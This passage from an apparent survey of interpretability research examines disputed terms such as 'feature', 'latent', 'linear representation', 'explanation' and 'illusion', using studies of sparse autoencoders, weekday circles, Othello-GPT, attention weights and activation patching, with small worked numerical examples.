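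Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic and argued that researchers should prioritize consistency. They also used the Hungarian algorithm, but only on the dictionary vectors. They reported an average similarity of about 0.80 between paired vectors for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger.

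| Study | Model | Latents per SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share of latents that match on both vectors | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Share of latents that match on both vectors | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of paired dictionary vectors | about 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average chance that a dictionary vector reappears in another run | about 75% |

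These numbers measure different things. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, Song and colleagues' measure would be 0.80, but at most 50% of the latents would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, which is a sensible way to find out what is attainable but doesn't show how consistent a typical SAE is. Even with those settings, the average similarity was only 0.51 for their rarest latents, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

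Part of the disagreement may be factual. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs were less consistent than older designs that penalise the sum of the feature activations, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their comparisons used different measures, settings and models, with Paulo and Belrose using GPT-2 and Song and colleagues using Pythia. Applying both measures to the same SAEs would show how much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "consistency".

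Good reconstruction does not guarantee consistency by any of these measures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But in one SAE design for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched latents in the reference SAE, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

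### What follows about the model

The percentages in the table describe latents, and we can't infer from them whether a language model has its own fixed set of features. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known vectors. SAEs with 160 latents recovered these vectors well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to one another was only 0.77. With so many spare latents, different runs could match the same true vector in different ways. Two SAEs can therefore disagree even when a correct set of features exists and both have nearly recovered it.

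Separate runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In the example with colours and shapes, every run of the larger SAE might find the same nine combinations because the penalty favours them, even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues' results have similar limits. The latents missing from a small SAE show that it missed some of the information in the activations, but the model may not use that information. The Einstein latent's breakdown shows that its vector is close to a sum of other vectors, not that GPT-2 identifies Einstein by combining "scientist" with "German". Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

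Gerasimov and colleagues come closer to a conclusion about the model. They replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction that left out some latents, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Because unstable latents are active less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still worsened prediction much less. Many of the unstable latents responded to superficial patterns, and the word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

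Although the unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. For example, one SAE might have the dictionary vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might have (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest similarity between a vector from one and a vector from the other is 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.7, none of the latents match, so a researcher who compared only individual latents would miss that the two SAEs cover the same space.

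Readers can easily miss these distinctions because papers often switch from "latent" to "feature". Paulo and Belrose define a "shared latent" and report that 42% of latents are shared. They then write that if each latent corresponds to a learned feature, close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. In their abstract, they drop this condition and report that 30% of "features" are shared in Llama. They are more careful in their overall conclusion, which is that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. Leask and colleagues define a latent in their glossary as a feature of the SAE "rather than a feature of the data", then define "novel latents" as "features in a larger SAE".

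### Why a "coffee" latent responded to coffins

Researchers have too many latents to label them all by hand, so they usually give a language model some texts on which a latent is active and ask it to describe what the latent responds to. This label is a hypothesis, which they test by scoring how well it predicts the latent's activity on other texts.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined labels of this kind on public SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1. One latent in layer 18 had the label "mentions of coffee and related terms", and it behaved as expected. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", it worked in German and Japanese too, and increasing its activity made the model write about coffee.

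A latent in layer 29 had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally completed with "coffin". When they added −20 times the latent's normal amount, bringing it to −19 times normal, the model wrote "casket" instead. The latent's effect on the model was consistent with its activity, so the mistake here was in the label.

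The scoring method can miss such a mistake. If "coffee" appeared in 98 of 100 texts that activated the latent and "coffin" in the other two, the label "references to coffee" would correctly describe 98 of them.

Other cases were harder to diagnose. A latent labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on a sentence about a camera's exposure. Ronge and colleagues suggest that the latent may mix several concepts or that its description may be wrong. They chose their examples by hand, so we don't know how common such errors are.

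Ronge and colleagues explicitly define a feature as a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This lets them ask whether a feature matches a human concept. If they defined features as only those properties people understand, the answer would always be yes.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) suggests that an accurate label may reveal little about what a model has learned. A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input text, so a latent can track a word that the network never learned to represent. Latents can also have good labels without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

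### Google DeepMind's proposal to say "latent"

Smith's team at Google DeepMind had already switched to calling SAE units "latents". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, used the word to distinguish these units from the conceptual features that, by hypothesis, make up a model's representations. A footnote acknowledged that some earlier papers had used "feature" for both, but the introduction still said that the release contained more than 30 million "learned features".

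Smith's post argued more fully that calling an SAE unit a feature is at best sloppy and at worst assumes that SAEs find what researchers hope they find. In his example, researchers can ask whether a network represents numbers, what form that representation takes, and whether a latent in a particular SAE captures it well. The network could represent numbers without the latent capturing that representation well, but this is hard to describe if the latent is already called "the number feature".

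One reader replied that "SAE feature" got in the way of clear thinking and hoped the rest of the field would follow. Another objected that the units are "not atomic". That would be a problem for "atom", the traditional name for an element of a dictionary, especially after Leask and colleagues' results. "Latent" doesn't imply that the units are atomic, but it has other meanings. In statistics, a latent variable is a hidden quantity that helps produce the data. Joshi and colleagues use the word in this sense for the unknown factors that some methods try to recover. This meaning is almost the opposite of a unit that an SAE has already produced.

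The field has only partly adopted the proposal. Paulo and Belrose, and Leask and colleagues, mostly write "latent" when they describe their methods but return to "feature" when they interpret the results. Song and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues mainly write "feature", while Ghosh and colleagues switch between the two words. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, but still calls an SAE's dictionary a "feature dictionary", just after using "features" for what the model itself represents. These papers are a small sample, but Joshi and colleagues also describe the SAE meaning of "feature" as the dominant one in 2026.

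Established phrases make it harder to replace "feature" with "latent". When one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one, researchers call this "feature splitting". Leask and colleagues keep that name in their glossary, although they define it as the splitting of a "latent".

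## "Direction" and "linear": the dispute over non-linear features

Much of interpretability research relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. If a model represents sentiment this way, making a film review more positive moves the model's activation in the same direction, whatever the film. Elhage and colleagues popularised the hypothesis in 2022, but the idea is older. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the vectors language models use for words, the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman".

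*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers it classified cite the hypothesis as a reason to use linear tools such as probes and SAEs. The survey separates a strong version, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover the feature in question.

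In a talk called *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, the statistician Victor Veitch said he had set out to learn whether the linear representation hypothesis was true, but soon gave that up and tried to work out what it meant.

### Three meanings of "linear representation"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found at least three meanings in earlier work:

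- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, can read the concept.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then proved how the three are related at the last step of a language model. At that step the model has a vector *λ* for the text so far and a vector *γ* for each word it could produce next. It gives each word a probability proportional to exp(*λ* · *γ*). Dividing one probability by another leaves only the difference between the two word vectors:

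log(P("queen") / P("king")) = *λ* · (*γ*("queen") − *γ*("king"))

If gendered word pairs such as "king" and "queen" all differ along one line, a vector along that line works as a linear probe for gender. But the vector that changes the gender of the output is generally different. It has to raise the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of the French "roi" relative to "king".

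Park and colleagues showed that the two vectors coincide if angles are measured in a particular way, which they call a causal inner product. Ordinary angles are unreliable here because word and text vectors can be transformed together in ways that change the angles between word vectors but leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The causal inner product reduces this ambiguity by requiring concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to be at right angles.

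Lee and colleagues point out that the proof of this result covers only the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles reported in this line of work occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are usually almost at right angles. The objection weakens the experimental evidence but does not affect the proofs.

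### Reading directions and writing directions

The vector that reads a concept can differ from the vector that changes it even in two dimensions. Suppose the activation for a film review is

*c*(1, 0) + *n*(1, 1)

where *c* is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The number *n* is something unrelated to sentiment, such as the review's length, and it varies much more than *c*.

One common way to find a direction for sentiment is to average the activations of the positive reviews and subtract the average for the negative ones. Since *n* has the same average in both groups, it cancels and leaves (1, 0). Another way is to train a linear probe. The activation is (*c* + *n*, *n*), so subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly *c*, and the best probe has weights (1, −1). A third method, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which activations vary most.

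| Method | Vector | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | Changes sentiment and leaves length alone |
| Best linear probe | (1, −1) | Reads sentiment and ignores length |
| Greatest variance | close to (1, 1) | Mostly follows length |

Researchers could call any of these "the sentiment direction", but using one in place of another causes errors. A negative review with *n* = 5 has the activation (5, 5). Adding (1, 0) produces (6, 5), the activation of a positive review of the same length. Adding (1, −1) instead produces (6, 4), which means *c* = 2 and *n* = 4, so it overshoots on sentiment and also changes the length. Halving the vector fixes the overshoot but still changes the length. Conversely, using (1, 0) as a probe gives 6 for the positive review but 8 for a negative review with *n* = 8.

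*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) turns this distinction into two hypotheses. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can also recover each value with little error. This requires the probe for sentiment, for example, to be nearly at right angles to the vector for length, but the vectors for sentiment and length need not be at right angles to each other.

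A network can satisfy the first hypothesis without the second. The toy network that stored three properties in a plane, described in the section on features, needed a non-linear step to recover even a single property cleanly. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most *k* of *m* features are present at once, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) neurons are enough with non-linear decoding, while the number needed for linear decoding grows roughly with the square of *k*. Allowing ten times as many features at once would then require very roughly ten times as many neurons with non-linear decoding and a hundred times as many with linear decoding. Researchers, including Elhage and colleagues, had often treated the two hypotheses as equivalent.

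Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why even comparing the two kinds of vector is risky. Software stores both as lists of the same length, but they change differently when the network is rewritten in different units. Suppose an engineer multiplies the second number in the toy activation by 10 and makes the next layer divide it by 10. The network's outputs don't change. The difference of means is still (1, 0), but the best probe is now (1, −0.1), and the cosine similarity between the two rises from 0.71 to 0.995. A researcher who reported this similarity as a fact about the network would partly be reporting the choice of units. Yao and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be meaningful if researchers state the geometry they assume. Their framework also implies that the freedom to change units varies between parts of a real network.

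Joshi and colleagues note that a probe can be highly accurate even when adding its direction to the activations does not reliably change behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless treats "vector arithmetic", "semantic directions" and "linear probes" as names for one broad observation. This is a reasonable summary of why people believe the hypothesis, but it hides the difference between a direction that predicts a feature and one that reliably changes behaviour, which matters to anyone choosing a vector to add.

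### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known dispute about the word "linear" began in May 2024 with *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, in which Engels, Liao and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped SAE latents that had similar dictionary vectors or were active on similar tokens, then reconstructed the model's activations from one group at a time. For three of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the reconstructed activations for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles in calendar order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

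To test whether models use these circles, the researchers posed problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems. The researchers then moved the activation for one day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the day problems despite having a circle for days, so the circle alone doesn't show that a model can do the arithmetic.

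The argument was about whether this result contradicted the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues defined the hypothesis as the claim that all representations are one-dimensional lines, and a circle is clearly not a line. That July, Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the definition he and his colleagues had given in 2022 "conflates two importantly different claims". One is that features are one-dimensional. The other is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which he described with two conditions:

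- Composition as addition: the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: the model represents a stronger or weaker version of a feature by making its vector longer or shorter.

Seven points on a circle can satisfy both conditions without being one-dimensional. For example, Monday could be at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and so on around the circle to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate. Projecting onto other lines can separate all seven days, but no line keeps every day equally far from its two neighbours. There is also no single vector for "the next day", because going from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78) and going from Tuesday to Wednesday means adding (−0.85, 0.19).

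Now suppose the model uses a third coordinate for sentiment. A positive text about Tuesday is then (0.62, 0.78, 1), which is the sum of the vectors for Tuesday and for positive sentiment. Doubling the Tuesday part gives a stronger representation of Tuesday. The circle is therefore linear by Olah's definition. A linear probe can also recognise each day. The probe for Tuesday multiplies each day's coordinates by Tuesday's and adds the results, which gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the others. A cut-off of 0.8 therefore picks out Tuesday, as long as all the days have normal intensity.

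Olah thought mathematical linearity was the more important of the two claims. He argued that most existing work could adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if representations don't combine by addition and scaling. He was not confident that his definition would last, and he considered adding a third condition about linear readability.

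Engels and colleagues later retitled their paper *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and it appeared under that name at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Its discussion presents the result as a refinement of the "one-dimensional linear representation hypothesis". This part of the dispute was about wording, since the circles, the interventions and the accuracy on calendar problems did not depend on the title, and Olah did not deny any of them.

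Other researchers still use the term in different ways despite the new wording. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) still defines the hypothesis in terms of one-dimensional subspaces. In September 2026, Lee and colleagues listed the weekday circle among the non-linear counterexamples, while Yao and colleagues called it compatible with linearity. Someone counting papers for and against the hypothesis could therefore count the same experiment on both sides.

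### Seven separate days or a continuous week

In his note, Olah also asked whether a model represents the days of the week as one continuous two-dimensional feature or as seven separate features that happen to lie on a circle. Definitions cannot settle this, but he suggested that if the model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence for a continuous feature.

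Engels and colleagues reported that in Mistral 7B, adding "very early" to a day moved its activation towards the previous day, and adding "very late" moved it towards the next. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that gave a clock time and a day. It found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

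They then checked whether the model used position on the circle to represent the time of day. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it equally far along a separate direction for time of day, outside the circle, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

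Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle in equal increments at layer 2 and measured the effect on layer 28. The layer 28 activations changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. An earlier study had found that the model's answers changed smoothly, but it intervened close to the output, where the model has little computation left. When Gupta and colleagues used the same prompts but intervened earlier in the model, the response changed in steps.

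For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the two days, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. The activation moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. A less certain day therefore has a shorter vector, which looks much like Olah's account of intensity as scaling.

These results favour seven separate states over a continuous week, which also makes it harder to call the circle a single feature. Engels and colleagues count a two-dimensional feature as reducible if part of it lies on a line and never occurs together with the rest. Read strictly, this definition seems to make seven separate spokes reducible, since each day could be split off as its own line. They replaced the strict definition with scores that allow for noise, and they did not require continuity, although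 they noted that it would improve one of the scores.

Gupta and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not extend to concepts such as colour, because weekdays are discrete to begin with. Part of the step-like pattern came from the model's scores for weekday names as possible next words, although the pattern did not disappear when they removed those scores. They cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to do the computation, but they don't claim that the circle is an illusion. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a particular model uses its circle.

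### Othello-GPT and the colour of a piece

In an earlier dispute, a change of label led to a discovery. Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white pieces. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board. They then trained probes to read the colour of the piece on each square from the model's activations. Linear probes did this poorly, while probes that were small neural networks did much better. This suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly.

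In 2023, Nanda and colleagues relabelled each piece as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes were 62–75% accurate for black and white, and 99% accurate for "mine" and "yours" at the model's fourth layer.

A simple calculation shows how the labels can make so much difference. Let *m* be 1 if the piece on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when *m* and *t* are equal and white when they differ:

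| Activation (*m*, *t*) | Owner | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | mine | black |
| (−1, −1) | yours | black |
| (1, −1) | mine | white |
| (−1, 1) | yours | white |

The first number alone distinguishes "mine" from "yours". But the black cases are at opposite corners of a square, and so are the white ones, so no straight line can separate the two colours. A linear probe can therefore classify at most three of the four cases correctly, while a non-linear probe can classify all four by multiplying *m* by *t*.

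The question "Is the board state linear?" was therefore partly about wording, because the answer depends on which set of labels people mean by "board state". Both sets describe the same board to anyone who knows whose turn it is. Li and colleagues' measurements were still correct, because Othello-GPT does not represent colour in a way that linear probes can read well. The discovery was that the model tracks the board from the point of view of the player about to move. Changing the labels did not guarantee 99% accuracy, since a model that stored absolute colours would have given the opposite pattern.

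But the case also sets a tempting precedent. Whenever a probe fails, a supporter of the hypothesis can look for another description of the property that makes it linear. If any description is allowed, no result can count against the hypothesis. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues would require researchers to name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data before making a claim. They call a feature *y* linearly represented if some weights *W* and constant *b* keep the average error of a linear readout below a stated tolerance *ε*:

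average of error(*W* · activation + *b*, *y*) ≤ *ε*

With an error tolerance of 5%, "mine or yours" counts as linear at Othello-GPT's fourth layer, but "black or white" does not. The two results no longer appear to conflict, because they concern different features. Showing that the model also uses the representation requires a separate causal test.

### Counterexamples that remain

Some reported counterexamples conflict even with Olah's wording. The clearest comes from Csordás and colleagues' 2024 study of gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a single vector at each step. Lee and colleagues describe the GRUs' code for an item's position in the sequence as concentric, like the layers of an onion, so distance from the centre carries information about position.

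In a simplified, one-dimensional version, a network stores two letters by adding two numbers. The letter A counts as +1 and B as −1, and the network divides the number for the second letter by ten:

| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| BB | −1.1 |
| BA | −0.9 |
| AB | 0.9 |
| AA | 1.1 |

A linear probe can read the first letter from the sign, but it can't read the second letter because the values for B and A alternate along the line, so no single cut-off separates them. Making the second letter's contribution ten times larger would represent an A in the first position rather than a stronger A. The code therefore violates intensity as scaling, even though the network combines the two letters by addition.

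This is good evidence that the strong version of the hypothesis does not hold for all neural networks. It is weaker evidence about current language models, because most are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each token and so have less need to pack a whole sequence into one.

The more recent counterexamples in Lee and colleagues' survey do involve transformers, but what they contradict is less clear. Two studies from 2025 found spiral representations, one of the numbers in two-digit addition and the other of the periodic table. A spiral needs more than one dimension, so it conflicts with the older wording. But its shape alone does not show that the model fails to combine features by addition or to represent intensity by scaling. The survey classifies these cases by shape and does not test them against Olah's conditions.

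Another 2025 study, by Merullo and colleagues, tested whether a single linear formula could capture a relation, for example by turning a model's activation for any country into its activation for that country's capital. Such formulas worked for relations between words that often occur together in the training data, but not for rarer ones, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive. Earlier work had found that models learned both relations well, so a failure to learn the relation doesn't fully explain the result. However, the experiment tests only whether the step from one representation to another is linear. A company and its chief executive could both have linear representations in Olah's sense even if no single formula connects them.

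## "Explanation" and "illusion": two disputes over what a result should be called

Researchers sometimes agree on most of an experiment's numbers but still argue about what to call the result. In 2019, two papers disagreed about whether attention weights are an "explanation" of a model's predictions. In 2023 and 2024, two others disagreed about whether a certain kind of patching result is an "illusion". Both words imply a judgment of the result, since people want explanations and try to avoid illusions.

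### Attention weights as reasons

The attention dispute mainly concerned a kind of network older than the transformer. This older network reads a text in both directions and produces one vector for each word. A single attention step then gives every word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network classifies the text from the weighted average of the vectors. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text, which made it easy to take the most brightly coloured words as the reason for the prediction.

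In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights give a "faithful" explanation, meaning one that shows why a model made its prediction. If they do, the paper argued, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

They first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others, one by gradient (how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word's input) and one by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task. For film reviews it was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes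 each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the difference came from the reading step. By the time the network assigns weights, the vector for "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so a high weight on that vector doesn't apply to the word alone.

They then kept everything else in the network fixed and changed the weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". A search for very different weights found a set that emphasised "was" instead. The model's output was 0.01 (strongly negative) with both sets. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

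For example, suppose a review has three words whose vectors contribute scores of −6, −2 and −4, and the network classifies the review from their weighted average. Weights of (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give −4. The two heat maps share no highlighted words, but the prediction is the same.

There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes from hospital records. Changing its attention weights often changed its answer, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that a text might have several valid explanations, and that the network's attention step might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights they had found.

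### "Not not" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. The film reviews averaged 179 words, so it is unsurprising that some other combination of weights gives the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that people use attention as *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

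They proposed four tests. The simplest was to give every word the same attention weight and see whether the model got worse. On two datasets of news articles, it barely did. On one, its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both datasets, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Next, they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention weights normally vary. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative weights found for those patients less remarkable.

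They also trained an adversary, a complete model that had to imitate the original's predictions on a whole dataset while using attention weights as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights for one text at a time, but on all four remaining datasets they found adversaries with clearly different weights and almost the same F1 scores as the original models. They concluded that attention weights can be manipulated, but much less easily than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

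Their last test checked whether the weights were useful outside the original model. They built a simpler network that processed each word without seeing its neighbours, and supplied it with weights from different sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
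| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The scores are F1 scores. The original model's weights were more useful than those the simpler network learned on its own, and except on the anaemia records they were also much more useful than the adversary's. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But Jain and Wallace asked whether the original model made its predictions because of those words, and the scores don't show that it did.

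In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, but "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Both sides could probably have accepted this conclusion.

### Faithful or plausible?

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the answer depends on the definition of explanation. Some authors use the word for any plausible account of a decision, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the decision was made. By that definition, it doesn't matter that other weights would give the same prediction. They accepted that these alternatives are a problem if an explanation has to be faithful, and that their own adversaries should worry anyone looking for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model.

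Distinguishing faithful from plausible explanation resolves much of the dispute, but it is a weak reply to Jain and Wallace's original paper. They said in their introduction that they meant faithful explanation, although they left "faithful" out of the title. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that judging plausibility requires asking people, which neither paper did.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, turned the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness into a rule for evaluating explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used, which could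 be worse than having no explanation.

They therefore warned against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, even indirectly. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words when its model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon do better by trusting the nicer-looking explanations, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

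Jacovi and Goldberg also identified assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. They read Jain and Wallace as relying on the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. Taken literally, the second assumption is false for ordinary software, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. An adversary with the same predictions and different weights may also be solving the task differently.

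Jacovi and Goldberg expected that researchers could always find a counterexample to perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies. They instead wanted measures of how faithful a method is, which could show that it is faithful enough for a particular task or type of input, but they did not offer one.

They didn't invent either term. They trace "faithful" in this sense to 1985 and list other names for roughly the same property, including "fidelity", "trustworthiness" and "descriptive accuracy". But later papers on attention adopted their wording. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites them for its definition of plausibility and notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Jain and Wallace's critique with inspiring new attention methods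 designed to improve both properties. It also reports a more basic objection from the subtitle of *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which asks why anyone would use attention as explanation when saliency methods already measure the importance of inputs.

The word "explanation" remained ambiguous. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, chose tasks where attention agrees well with other measures of importance and tested whether showing it to people increased their trust in the model and their reliance on it. They concluded that attention cannot be used as an explanation. They tested something different from Jain and Wallace, although their title sounds like support for that earlier work. Also, a faithful explanation of a bad model ought to reduce trust.

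Some researchers still use attention to explain predictions, though they now tend to check the explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, cites both sides and adopts the argument that attention is "an" explanation. It then tests faithfulness by removing the sentences with the most attention to see whether the predictions change. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why language models use a word after being told not to. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the forbidden word, that word received 1.1% of the attention when the model used it and 1.2% when the model avoided it. The paper adds that attention weights show how a model routes information but don't directly show whether the model uses that information.

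### A direction that seems to carry a variable

The dispute about "illusion" concerns a more precise form of activation patching. Instead of replacing a whole activation, a researcher replaces only the part that lies along one direction. If *a* is the activation in the run to be changed, *b* is the activation in another run and *v* is a vector of length 1, the new activation is

*a* + (*b* · *v* − *a* · *v*)*v*

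In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction *v* so that patching along it changes the model's answer in a chosen way. The hope is that the model stores the relevant information along *v*.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, used a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. The network receives a number *x* and computes three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is the third number plus twice the second, so it always returns *x*. The first hidden number is a copy of *x* but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries *x* to the output.

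Suppose we run the network on *x* = 1, which gives the hidden state *a* = (1, 0, 1). We then patch in values from a run on *x* = 3, where the hidden state is *b* = (3, 0, 3). To patch along (1, 1, 0), we scale it to length 1, which gives *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Then *a* · *v* is 1/√2 and *b* · *v* is 3/√2. The difference is √2, and multiplying it by *v* gives (1, 1, 0). Adding this to *a* gives (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

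| What the patch replaces | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second numbers | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

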